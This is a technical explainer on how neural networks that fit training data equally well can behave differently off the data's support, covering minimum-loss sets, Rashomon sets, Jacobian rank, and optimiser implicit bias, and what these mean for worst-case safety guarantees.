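# Neural networks that fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and what this means for worst-case guarantees

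## What training fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It combines an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, with these parameters through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The output may be a label, a number, or a probability for each possible next word. A training procedure automatically adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a collection of examples.

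Modern networks often have more parameters than the training examples can determine, so many different settings match the examples equally well. Some of these settings arrange the parameters differently but compute the same function. Others compute functions that agree on every training example but differ elsewhere, sometimes sharply. This makes it hard to guarantee what a network will do on untested inputs.

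### Training loss and spare parameters

Training starts from a dataset of n examples, each an input x paired with a desired output y. The training loss is a single number for how badly the network misses them. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, a review of the theory, use the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

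Here θ stands for all the parameters and f for the function the network computes with them. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer works out how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the starting parameters are also random. A single number, the seed, determines these random choices.

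A curve through five points shows what can go wrong. Put the points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with y = x at each. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, and exactly one such polynomial (here the straight line itself) passes through all five points. Degree five gives six coefficients for the same five points. Now every curve of the form

f(x) = x + c · (x + 2)(x + 1)x(x − 1)(x − 2)

has a training loss of zero, because the product vanishes at all five points whatever the value of c.

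| c | Error at the five training points | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 123 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.9 | −117 |

The training loss gives no reason to prefer one row over another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a line or plane of solutions.

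A network is over-parametrised when it has more adjustable parameters than its training data can determine. E and colleagues write that the loss function largely determines the solution when there are fewer parameters than examples. When there are more, infinitely many settings often minimise the loss, and the details of the training algorithm decide which one it reaches. For m parameters and n examples, these settings form a surface of dimension m − n.

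Large errors away from the training data can occur even without spare parameters. E and colleagues also show the Runge phenomenon, a classical result about fitting a high-degree polynomial to evenly spaced points on a smooth bump. The error is zero at the points but can be very large between them, even when only one polynomial of that degree fits. Zero training loss therefore does not limit the error elsewhere, and with over-parametrisation that error also depends on which fit the training run happens to reach.

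### The minimum-loss set and the near-minimum set

A network's minimum-loss set consists of all the parameter settings that reach the lowest achievable training loss. For the degree-five polynomial, this set is a straight line in the six-dimensional space of coefficients, with one point for each value of c. A network's minimum-loss set also contains different settings that compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. The settings of interest are those that compute different functions.

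Often no setting of the weights reaches the minimum loss exactly. Classification networks are usually trained on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. With two classes and a score z in favour of the right one, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). This is 0.31 at z = 1, 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10, but never zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) states that if some choice of weights lets a linear classifier get every example right, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it exactly zero. Doubling such weights always lowers the loss further, so the minimum-loss set is, strictly speaking, empty.

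Hence the near-minimum set, which contains all parameter settings whose loss lies within a stated small tolerance ε of the lowest.

Large language models need the tolerance for a different reason. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and text is not fully predictable. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) split the cross-entropy loss into an irreducible part, which is the uncertainty in the text itself given what came before, and a reducible part, which is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They place the irreducible part between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte for web text from August 2026 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

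That floor applies to fresh text. On its training text, a network could in principle go lower by memorising which token came next, but only if it had enough capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models, with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, store about 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. The paper also mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the same rate holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token, which is far too little to fit its training text exactly.

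Such a model is not over-parametrised if we simply compare its number of parameters with the number of tokens. Even so, the data do not fully determine its predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models differing only in their seed make different next-token predictions, and that these differences shrink only slowly as the models grow.

Training loss is an average, so a network whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum can still have a large excess loss on a few examples. A tolerance of 0.001, for instance, allows an excess loss of 1,000 on one example in a million. Networks in a near-minimum set can therefore fail badly even on rare training inputs, while networks with exactly zero training loss cannot.

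### Average error and worst output

People who ask whether a trained network "works" may mean any of three quantities, which are easy to confuse.

The most common measure of a trained network's performance is its average error on new data from the same source as the training data. Developers estimate it on a test set that they kept out of training. D'Amour and colleagues describe this check as a kind of contract about the network's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution, and it covers nothing else.

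Another measure is still an average error, but on a shifted source, where the test data differ from the training data in some specific way. For instance, someone may have added noise to the photographs or collected them by another method.

The worst output over a region is a different sort of quantity. Watanabe (2026), in *The Off-Support Barrier*, defines it for a box R, meaning that each coordinate of the input lies between two limits, and a score g that is positive when the output is unsafe:

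V(θ) = sup g(x; θ) over all x in R

The "sup" is the least upper bound, which for most purposes is the largest value. The network is unsafe on R if V(θ) is above zero, even if only one input in the box makes it so.

One line is enough to pull these quantities apart:

f(x) = x + a · max(0, x − 2)

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. The term x is also a combination of two ReLUs, so the whole function is a small neural network. Suppose that training inputs always fall between −2 and 2 and that the right answer is always x. The interval from −2 to 2 is the support of the training distribution, the region of inputs that it can produce; inputs outside it are off-support. On the support the second term is zero, so the network is exactly right for every value of a, and more data from the same source cannot determine a. Plain gradient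 descent also leaves a at its starting value, because the slope of the loss with respect to a is zero on every training example.

When a = 10, the same-source average error is zero. Suppose a shifted source draws one input in a thousand evenly from between 2 and 3, and the rest from the old interval. The average error, measured as the absolute difference from x, rises to 0.005, which most people would accept, but the worst error between −2 and 3 is 10. When a = 1,000,000, the worst error is 1,000,000 and the same-source average is still zero.

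A bound on the worst error over a region also bounds every average error over inputs from that region. The reverse does not hold, even inside the support, because an average gives little weight to rare inputs and can be low when the error on some of them is large.

Safety also requires different evidence from average performance. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers test text-generating systems, points out that a representative sample is enough to assess average performance, but safety evaluation has to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including in edge cases. If a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs from the same source. This doesn't show that it never fails on those inputs, and it doesn't establish a failure rate for inputs from other sources.

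### Underspecification, Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Researchers have several names for the coexistence of equally good models, with slightly different meanings. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and found the same basic object called a Rashomon set, a set of good models and an ε-level set. It uses "multiplicity" as the umbrella term. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they are close on every chosen measure of performance but differ by more than a stated threshold on some other measure that matters.

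Papers measure equal fit differently. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), a Rashomon set contains the models whose expected loss over the whole population is within ε of a reference model's. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, describe the set by empirical loss, the loss on a given dataset, relative to the best model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses error on a test set. A network that has memorised its training examples and learned nothing general has a very low training loss, but it would not qualify under the definitions based on population loss or test error.

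In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) study a narrower problem. They ask whether any classifier whose error rate on the training data is within ε of a baseline's contradicts the baseline on a training example. In their toy problem of 100 points, four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, each with 75 points right, and any two of them disagree on 50 points. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted its predictions for over 17% of the people.

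Marx and colleagues also prove that the share of training examples on which two such classifiers conflict is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. If the baseline gets every training example right and ε is zero, this limit is zero, so there is no predictive multiplicity on the training data. Networks that interpolate, meaning they fit every training example exactly, can therefore disagree only on other inputs, and measurements on the training set alone will miss all of that disagreement.

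D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" to describe a property of a training pipeline. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) lists what a pipeline includes: the data and their preprocessing, the class of models, the optimiser and the validation protocol. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in deployment, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they changed only the seed. This definition covers only predictors the pipeline could return, whereas a minimum-loss set contains every parameter setting with the lowest loss, including settings that no realistic training run would reach.

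| Term | What has to be equal or close | Where the models may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-loss set | Training loss, exactly at the lowest value | Any input outside the training data |
| Near-minimum set | Training loss, within ε of the lowest | Any input, including rare training examples |
| Predictive multiplicity | Training error rate, within ε of a baseline | Predictions on the training data |
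| Rashomon set | Expected loss, empirical loss or test error, within ε | Whatever the author is studying |
| Underspecification | Held-out performance on same-source data | Behaviour in deployment |

The size of any of these sets is a poor guide to how much its members differ. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting parameters often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the order of the data, but the networks it produced disagreed more.

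### Why safety claims concern the worst output

Claiming that a system is safe usually means claiming that it will never do certain things. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts this with mainstream AI research, where a 99.9% success rate counts as excellent. A safety claim has to rule out the remaining 0.1%. Navaie draws an analogy to commercial aviation, which aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but does not propose that figure as a target because AI lacks aviation's failure statistics and well-defined ways of failing.

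The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training typically maximises average performance and can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events. Even if an AI assistant is generally safe, a single suggestion that leads to large-scale harm would be a catastrophe. Searching for inputs that cause harmful behaviour helps, but there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

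None of this shows that trained networks have terrible worst outputs. The one-line network above proves that a perfect training loss is compatible with an arbitrarily bad output off the support, but the proof lets us set a = 1,000,000 by hand. A training run that starts from small random numbers would be very unlikely to produce that value. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an online essay, makes the general point that gradient descent does not search for the most dangerous network available, so what matters is how common such networks are, not whether one exists. Likewise, the existence of a safe network that fits the data does not help if training returns a different one.

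If a network has reached the lowest training loss, or come within a small tolerance of it, what can we guarantee about its worst output over a region the training data did not cover? And if the loss alone guarantees little, what must we know about the training procedure or the finished network to give a guarantee?

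## The set of networks that fit the data, described mathematically

To know what the lowest training loss guarantees, we need to know which parameter settings reach it and which functions they compute. Counting parameters and training examples gives the dimension of the set of these settings. That dimension is a poor guide to behaviour, because the settings in a high-dimensional set may compute infinitely many different functions or all compute the same one.

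### The dimension of the minimum-loss set

With one desired output per example, n training examples give n equations in the d parameters. If each equation removes one dimension, the solutions form the surface of dimension d − n that E and colleagues describe. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that the dimension is d − n for almost any dataset. Cooper (2020) states the version for several outputs in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

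Suppose a network has d parameters and b outputs, its outputs vary smoothly with the parameters, and it is trained with squared-error loss on n examples whose inputs are all different. If d is larger than bn, the parameter settings with zero loss generically form a smooth surface, possibly empty, of dimension d − bn. For example, with 82,205 parameters, ten outputs and 6,000 training images, the dimension is 82,205 − 60,000 = 22,205. From any point on the surface, the loss rises in bn independent directions.

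"Generically" means that the statement can fail for special datasets, but an arbitrarily small change to the data makes it true. For example, it fails for the network f(x) = u·v·w·x, with parameters u, v and w, when the only training example is x = 1 with y = 0. Zero loss then requires uvw = 0, so the solutions form three intersecting planes, and the set is not smooth where they meet. If the label is 0.001 instead, the solutions form smooth curved sheets of dimension two, as the formula predicts.

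To show that a small change to the labels is always enough, Cooper collects the errors on all the examples into one list of bn numbers. The zero-loss set is smooth and has the expected dimension if, at every solution, small parameter changes can move these errors independently. Sard's theorem implies that this condition fails only for a set of labels with zero volume, so shifting the labels slightly can always make it hold.

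The surface can be empty even when the network has more parameters than data points, because the network's form may not allow it to fit the data. The same three-parameter network cannot fit both x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 5, since doubling x always doubles its output. The formula gives a dimension of 3 − 2 = 1, but there are no solutions.

Cooper also shows that this can't happen if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, with an activation function that is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at n different points, then gives each neuron a threshold just to the left of a different point. The leftmost example activates one neuron, the next activates two, and so on. Working from left to right, we can then choose one output weight at a time to fit each example without changing the network's outputs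 on the earlier ones. Cooper expects solutions to exist at much smaller widths too.

### Harmless and consequential freedom

Moving in many directions along this surface leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 2 doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change exactly. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so each hidden neuron contributes a direction of this kind. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that every ReLU architecture therefore has fewer independent ways to change its function than it has parameters.

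This rescaling is a parameter symmetry, a change of parameters that leaves the output the same on every input. Unlike symmetries, off-support freedom matters for a safety guarantee, because it consists of parameter directions that leave the outputs on the support unchanged but alter them elsewhere.

Watanabe separates the two with a pair of matrices. The Jacobian J_S has a column for each parameter and a row for each output at each input in the support. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that parameter increases. The Jacobian J_X is built in the same way, but its rows cover every input in the whole input space. The rank of either matrix is the number of independent parameter directions that change at least one of the outputs it covers. Then

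(d − rank J_S) = (d − rank J_X) + (rank J_X − rank J_S)

The left side counts all the directions that leave the outputs on the support unchanged. Of these, d − rank J_X are symmetries, and rank J_X − rank J_S are off-support freedom. The identity only adds and subtracts rank J_X, but it is useful because it counts the harmless directions (the symmetries) separately from the dangerous ones (the off-support freedom).

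The support usually contains far more inputs than the training set does. If we build J_S from the n training inputs alone, the left side becomes Cooper's d − bn for a generic dataset. The difference in ranks then also includes the freedom to change the network's outputs at unseen inputs inside the support.

A network with three parameters and two input coordinates is small enough to work through by hand:

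f(x) = u·v·x₁ + w·x₂

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1, and treat that single point as the support. The output there is uv, so the loss is zero whenever uv = 1, whatever w is. Cooper's formula correctly gives 3 − 1 = 2 free directions.

At an input (x₁, x₂), the derivatives with respect to u, v and w are v·x₁, u·x₁ and x₂. At (1, 0) they are (v, u, 0), so J_S has rank 1. The input (0, 1) adds the independent row (0, 0, 1), and the row for any other input is a combination of these two, so J_X has rank 2. The identity becomes 2 = 1 + 1. One dimension is the symmetry, which raises u while lowering v so that uv stays at 1, and the other is the off-support freedom, which is w.

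| u | v | w | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Largest absolute output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | −1,000 | 1 | −1,000 | 1,001 |

The last column covers the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The largest absolute output on that box is 1 + |w|, which has no upper limit over the minimum-loss set.

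The network f(x) = u·v·w·x₁, fitted to the same example, also has three parameters, one equation and two free directions. But zero loss requires uvw = 1, so every zero-loss setting computes the same function, x₁. The two networks have the same value of d − rank J_S, yet the worst output is unbounded for the first and exactly 1 for the second. Watanabe concludes that no measure of degeneracy computed on the support alone can determine how much the network's function can vary off the support.

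### The two kinds of freedom in ReLU networks

ReLU has a corner at zero, so Cooper's theorem does not apply to it directly. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, prove a local counterpart. For any fixed set of inputs, around almost every parameter setting, the nearby settings that give the same outputs on those inputs form a smooth surface. Its dimension is the number of parameters minus the rank of the Jacobian for those inputs.

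The size of the symmetry term is also known. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that, for every architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons, the maximum rank of J_X is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. At parameter settings that reach this maximum, rescaling accounts for all the continuous symmetry.

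Other parameter settings have extra symmetries. For example, suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights. Its inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so it always outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights don't change the network's output on any input. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with 5,000 parameter settings per architecture, the share of settings without extra symmetries rose with width and fell with depth. Removing useless neurons does not always remove the extra symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks that have them even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function.

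Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured these ranks in networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The networks had three hidden layers of equal width and between 809 and 82,205 parameters. They trained each network on 6,000 images, then computed the Jacobian's rank on those images, on 20,000 other digit images and on 40,000 images of random noise.

On the noise images, the rank was nearly always the theoretical maximum, so there was little symmetry beyond rescaling. On the digit images, the rank was lower, and it fell further below the maximum in larger networks. In networks with up to about 21,000 parameters, the training images and the other digit images gave almost the same rank. This suggests that only images unlike digits could have constrained the remaining directions, and that more digit images would not have. In larger networks, the training images gave a lower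 rank than the other digit images, so the training images also left some freedom in how the network behaved on other digits.

Part of the reason is that many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every digit, so the weights attached to them never affect the output on digits. Random noise makes those pixels nonzero, so the same weights then affect the output. However, a rank only counts directions and does not measure how far the outputs move along them, so these experiments do not show that the trained classifiers had extreme outputs on noise.

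*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) includes a similar measurement for the activation function HardTanh, which computes max(−1, min(t, 1)) and so has corners at −1 and +1. When the inputs crossed only the upper corner, the rank in every fully connected network was the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. This leaves one free direction per hidden neuron, as in a ReLU network. But HardTanh has no rescaling symmetry, and inputs that also cross the lower corner can fix the scale of each neuron. These directions are therefore off-support freedom if the data never reach the lower corner.

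### Changing a network without changing its loss

The term a·relu(x − 2) in the earlier one-line network is zero on all the training data but adds 3a to the output at x = 5. The same construction works with many input coordinates whenever the support is bounded. In any direction, there is a threshold beyond the furthest point of the support, and a neuron that becomes active only past that threshold can be added without changing the output on the support.

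This neuron and the one described above, with negative bias and weights, both output zero on every training example. The earlier neuron outputs zero everywhere, so its outgoing weight has no effect, but this neuron's outgoing weight controls the network's output in a region that contains no training data.

Three neurons can also place a bump between training points, inside the support:

10h · [relu(x − 0.4) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) + relu(x − 0.6)]

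Below x = 0.4 all three terms are zero. The bump then rises linearly to h at x = 0.5 and falls linearly back to zero at x = 0.6. Above x = 0.6 the three slopes, 1, −2 and 1, sum to zero, so the function stays at zero. Adding the bump to a network leaves the training loss unchanged if no training input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

We can make the bump narrower without lowering it. If it extends a distance δ on either side of its peak, the factor 10h becomes h/δ. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average change in the output is then hδ:

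| δ | Average change when h = 1 | Largest change when h = 1 | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

A test set of 10,000 random inputs would miss the bump in the last row about 98% of the time. Narrow bumps have steep slopes (see the slope column), which require large weights, and a limit on the Lipschitz constant would rule out the steepest ones.

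More data helps, but the amount required grows very quickly with the number of input coordinates. For example, dividing each of ten coordinates into five intervals of width 0.2 gives 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, boxes, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers can put a bump inside any box that contains no example. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. They consider training algorithms that guarantee a given accuracy at every input, whichever ReLU network of a given architecture generated the data. Under very general assumptions, the minimum number of examples any such algorithm needs grows exponentially with both the depth of the network and the number of input coordinates. The result concerns guarantees across a whole class of target functions, so a particular, simpler target may need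 far fewer examples.

### What the data distribution leaves undetermined

Watanabe turns the off-support constructions into a general proposition. Two parameter settings are equivalent if their predictions agree on the support, except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. Equivalent settings can still differ on a safety property that depends on outputs off the support, such as "the output never exceeds 10 between x = 4 and x = 5". The model class and the data distribution therefore do not determine whether such a property holds.

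The training loss depends on the parameters only through the network's predictions on the training data. Two parameter settings that give the same predictions on every input the data distribution can produce therefore have the same loss on any dataset drawn from it, however large, but they can still behave differently on other inputs. For example, if a network computes a·relu(x − 2), the data lie between −1 and 1, and the right answer is always 0, then a = 0 and a = 5 both fit perfectly. At x = 5, however, the network outputs 0 with a = 0 and 15 with a = 5.

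Watanabe assumes that such a pair exists, but some model classes do not contain one. For the model f(x) = w·x, data between −1 and 1 determine w, which determines the output at x = 1,000. The proposition therefore applies only when functions in the model class can differ enough outside the data's support to change the property in question. The ReLU constructions make this possible if the network has a spare neuron.

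Giving some training examples more weight does not make the data determine an off-support property, because the support stays the same. This also holds when developers show a network rare examples more often, change the order of difficulty in which examples appear, or weight the loss towards important cases. In the u-v-w example, counting the single training point a thousand times changes the loss from (uv − 1)² to 1,000(uv − 1)², which still does not involve w. But adding a new example at (0, 1) with a desired output of 0 forces w to be 0.

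Watanabe describes reweighting as provably ineffective for such properties, but the proof supports a weaker claim. Reweighting cannot make the data determine these properties, but it can change the path of gradient descent and therefore which equivalent parameter setting a training run reaches. It can also reduce errors on rare inputs inside the support if training has not yet reached zero loss. Extending the support is a more direct remedy, though Watanabe warns that the inputs that need covering can change as the model changes.

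The proposition shows that a bad off-support output is possible, but it does not give the probability of one. Suppose we draw u, v and w independently from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the draws that fit the example closely. The example does not involve w, so w keeps its original distribution, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds 10 is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. If w instead has a standard deviation of 100, the chance is 92%. The minimum-loss set is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the probability. The probability depends on how the parameters were chosen, which for a trained network means the starting values and the path of gradient descent.

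### When zero loss does determine the function

Some minimum-loss sets contain infinitely many weight settings that all compute the same function. The clearest cases come from student-teacher problems, in which a fixed network, the teacher, labels the data and another network, the student, learns from them. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies networks that add up ReLU neurons with no biases and no adjustable output weights. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the loss is the average over that whole distribution, as if there were unlimited data.

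In this setting, a student with zero loss has only neurons that are scaled-down copies of teacher neurons, possibly scaled to zero. The scales of each teacher neuron's copies add up to 1. Every such student computes the teacher's function. If the student has exactly as many neurons as the teacher, the solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons. With one extra neuron, the student can split a teacher neuron into shares of, say, 30% and 70%, and infinitely many such splits are possible.

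*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) extends the description to networks with biases and output weights, again with unlimited normally distributed inputs. If a surplus neuron has an output weight of zero, its other parameters can take any value. With ten input coordinates, 5 teacher neurons and 100 student neurons, the student has 1,200 parameters, and the zero-loss set contains a flat piece of dimension 1,045 in which every network computes the same function.

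Araya and colleagues also show that groups of active neurons can cancel each other out on every input. Any straight line t can be written as relu(t) − relu(−t), which takes two neurons. The lines x − 1, −2x and x + 1 add up to zero, so the six neurons that compute them also add up to zero everywhere. Three of those neurons, relu(x − 1) − 2·relu(x) + relu(x + 1), form a bump, and the other three form its exact negative. Removing either group of three leaves a bump of the kind described above.

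These results depend on what the data cover. A normal distribution gives some probability to every region of the input space, so no region lies outside its support, and two continuous networks that agree except on a set of zero probability agree everywhere. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) likewise assumes an infinite dataset when it describes a connected surface of solutions for students wider than necessary. In its experiment, all 50 students of width 10 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. With a finite training set, or inputs confined to a bounded region, networks could again fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere.

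The activation function can also limit how much networks that fit the data can differ elsewhere. Tanh, the sigmoid and the exponential are analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. Two analytic functions that agree throughout a solid region, however small, must agree everywhere. So if the support contains such a region, two tanh networks that agree on the whole support cannot differ outside it. The u-v-w network is analytic too, but the rule does not apply because its support is a single point. Nor does it apply to digit images with permanently black pixels, because those images fill no solid region of the input space.

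Even where the rule applies, it requires exact agreement, so it does not cover functions that differ even slightly. The function log(1 + e^(50(x − 2)))/50 is a smooth, analytic version of relu(x − 2). Adding 1,000 times this function to a network's output raises the output by about 3,000 at x = 5 and by less than 4 × 10⁻²¹ at any input below 1. For data between −1 and 1, ordinary computer arithmetic would usually round that difference away. An analytic network can therefore have a nearly perfect loss and a very large output elsewhere, so the set of networks with near-minimum loss still allows large differences away from the data, even where the rule prevents them in the set with exactly minimum loss.

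A few results hold with only finitely many examples. In *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023) study networks with one hidden layer, no biases and an analytic activation function such as the exponential. Tanh and the sigmoid also qualify after almost any small horizontal shift. They assume that the target is a network of the same kind, no wider than the one being trained, and that the labels contain no noise. They call a zero-loss parameter setting perfect if the network matches the target on every input, and imperfect if it only fits the examples.

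The perfect settings form several branches. Each branch has a threshold number of examples, never more than the number of parameters. Once the dataset reaches that threshold, no imperfect setting lies in the immediate neighbourhood of the branch. In their worked example, the student adds two exponential neurons and has six parameters, while the target has one neuron:

a₁·e^(w₁·x) + a₂·e^(w₂·x)

Here x has two coordinates, so w₁ and w₂ have two components each. The network can match the target if one neuron reproduces it and the other has an output weight of zero. The second neuron's two input weights can then take any values, and four examples separate this branch from the imperfect settings. Alternatively, both neurons can have the target's input weights, with output weights that sum to the target's. Separating this branch takes five examples. Both counts are below the network's six parameters,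 so it is still over-parametrised when each branch separates.

The rank identity is exact for first-order changes, but it can overstate the true symmetry at special points such as those on the shared branch. The Jacobian over all inputs has rank 3 there, so the identity gives 6 − 3 = 3 symmetry directions. Only one continuous change, moving output weight from one neuron to the other, preserves the function exactly. Along the other two directions the output changes, but its first derivative at the starting point is zero.

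The separation is only local. With fewer than six examples, imperfect settings generally exist elsewhere in the parameter space, and we cannot tell from zero loss alone which kind of setting a training run has reached. To use the result as a guarantee, we would have to know that the run ended close to a perfect branch.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe another local uniqueness result, for deep ReLU networks. The Jacobian on a finite set of inputs has rank at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. If it reaches that maximum, then under mild conditions any nearby parameter setting with the same outputs on those inputs differs only by rescaling. Enough random inputs from a distribution that covers the whole input space will very probably bring the rank to the largest value possible for a given network.

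Meeting this condition takes a lot of data. An example with b outputs adds at most b to the rank, so the number of examples times b must be at least the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The largest digit classifier above had 82,205 parameters, 255 hidden neurons and ten outputs, so it would need at least 8,195 images, but its training set had 6,000. Even the 20,000 other digit images did not bring the rank to its maximum, because the missing directions affect only images that do not look like digits.

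## How the training procedure picks one network from the set

The earlier network f(x) = u·v·x₁ + w·x₂ has a loss of (uv − 1)² on its one training example. This loss doesn't depend on w, so gradient descent never changes w. Runs that start at w = 0 and w = 5 can both reach zero loss, but at the input (0, 1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 5.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some minimum-loss solutions rather than others, even though they all have the same loss. It depends on the starting parameters and on the optimiser, the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into parameter changes. We can often work out exactly which solution a run reaches for linear models, but for practical networks the theory covers only special cases and limits that a real run may never approach.

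### Weight penalties

Developers can make a preference explicit by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. With a small positive number λ, the total for the example becomes

(uv − 1)² + λ(u² + v² + w²)

The slope with respect to w is now 2λw, so each gradient step multiplies w by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the step size. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, w halves about every 350 steps and approaches zero from any starting value.

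In return, the network no longer fits its example exactly. The slopes with respect to u and v are also zero at a minimum, so (1 − uv)·v = λu and (1 − uv)·u = λv. If λ is below 1, the best solution has u = v and uv = 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.01 the network outputs 0.99 instead of 1.

As λ approaches zero, this solution approaches w = 0 with u and v both 1 (or both −1). These are the minimum-norm solutions, with the smallest u² + v² + w² of all settings with zero loss. But w also shrinks more slowly when λ is smaller. With λ = 0.000001, w takes about 3.5 million steps to halve, so a penalty weak enough not to disturb the fit may not remove w before training stops.

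AdamW, a popular optimiser that shrinks the weights in a separate step, has a different bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Xie and Li for smooth models and losses. If AdamW converges, it converges to a point that meets the standard conditions for a local minimum of the loss under a cap on the largest absolute weight. In the u-v-w network, any w below the cap meets those conditions, so the result does not show that w goes to zero, although the shrinking step drives it there.

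### Three optimisers from the same starting point

The optimiser affects which network training picks, even with the same starting point and no penalty. Suppose we train the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with squared error on the single example x = (1, 2), y = 5, starting with both weights at zero. A change in w₂ moves the output twice as far as the same change in w₁, so the slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is always twice the slope with respect to w₁.

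- Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to their slopes, so they stay on the line (c, 2c). The fit requires c + 4c = 5, which gives (1, 2).
- Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope and changes both weights by the same amount, so they stay on the line (s, s). The fit requires 3s = 5, which gives (5/3, 5/3), provided that the steps shrink enough for the run to settle.
- Steepest coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest slope, which is always w₂. The fit requires 2w₂ = 5, which gives (0, 2.5).

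| Optimiser | Final weights | Sum of absolute weights | Euclidean length | Largest absolute weight | Output at (10, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 8.33 |
| Steepest coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −12.5 |

All three training methods reach zero loss, but each minimises a different norm, or measure of size. Gradient descent minimises the Euclidean length of the weights (the ℓ2 norm), sign descent minimises the largest absolute weight (ℓ∞), and coordinate descent minimises the sum of absolute weights (ℓ1).

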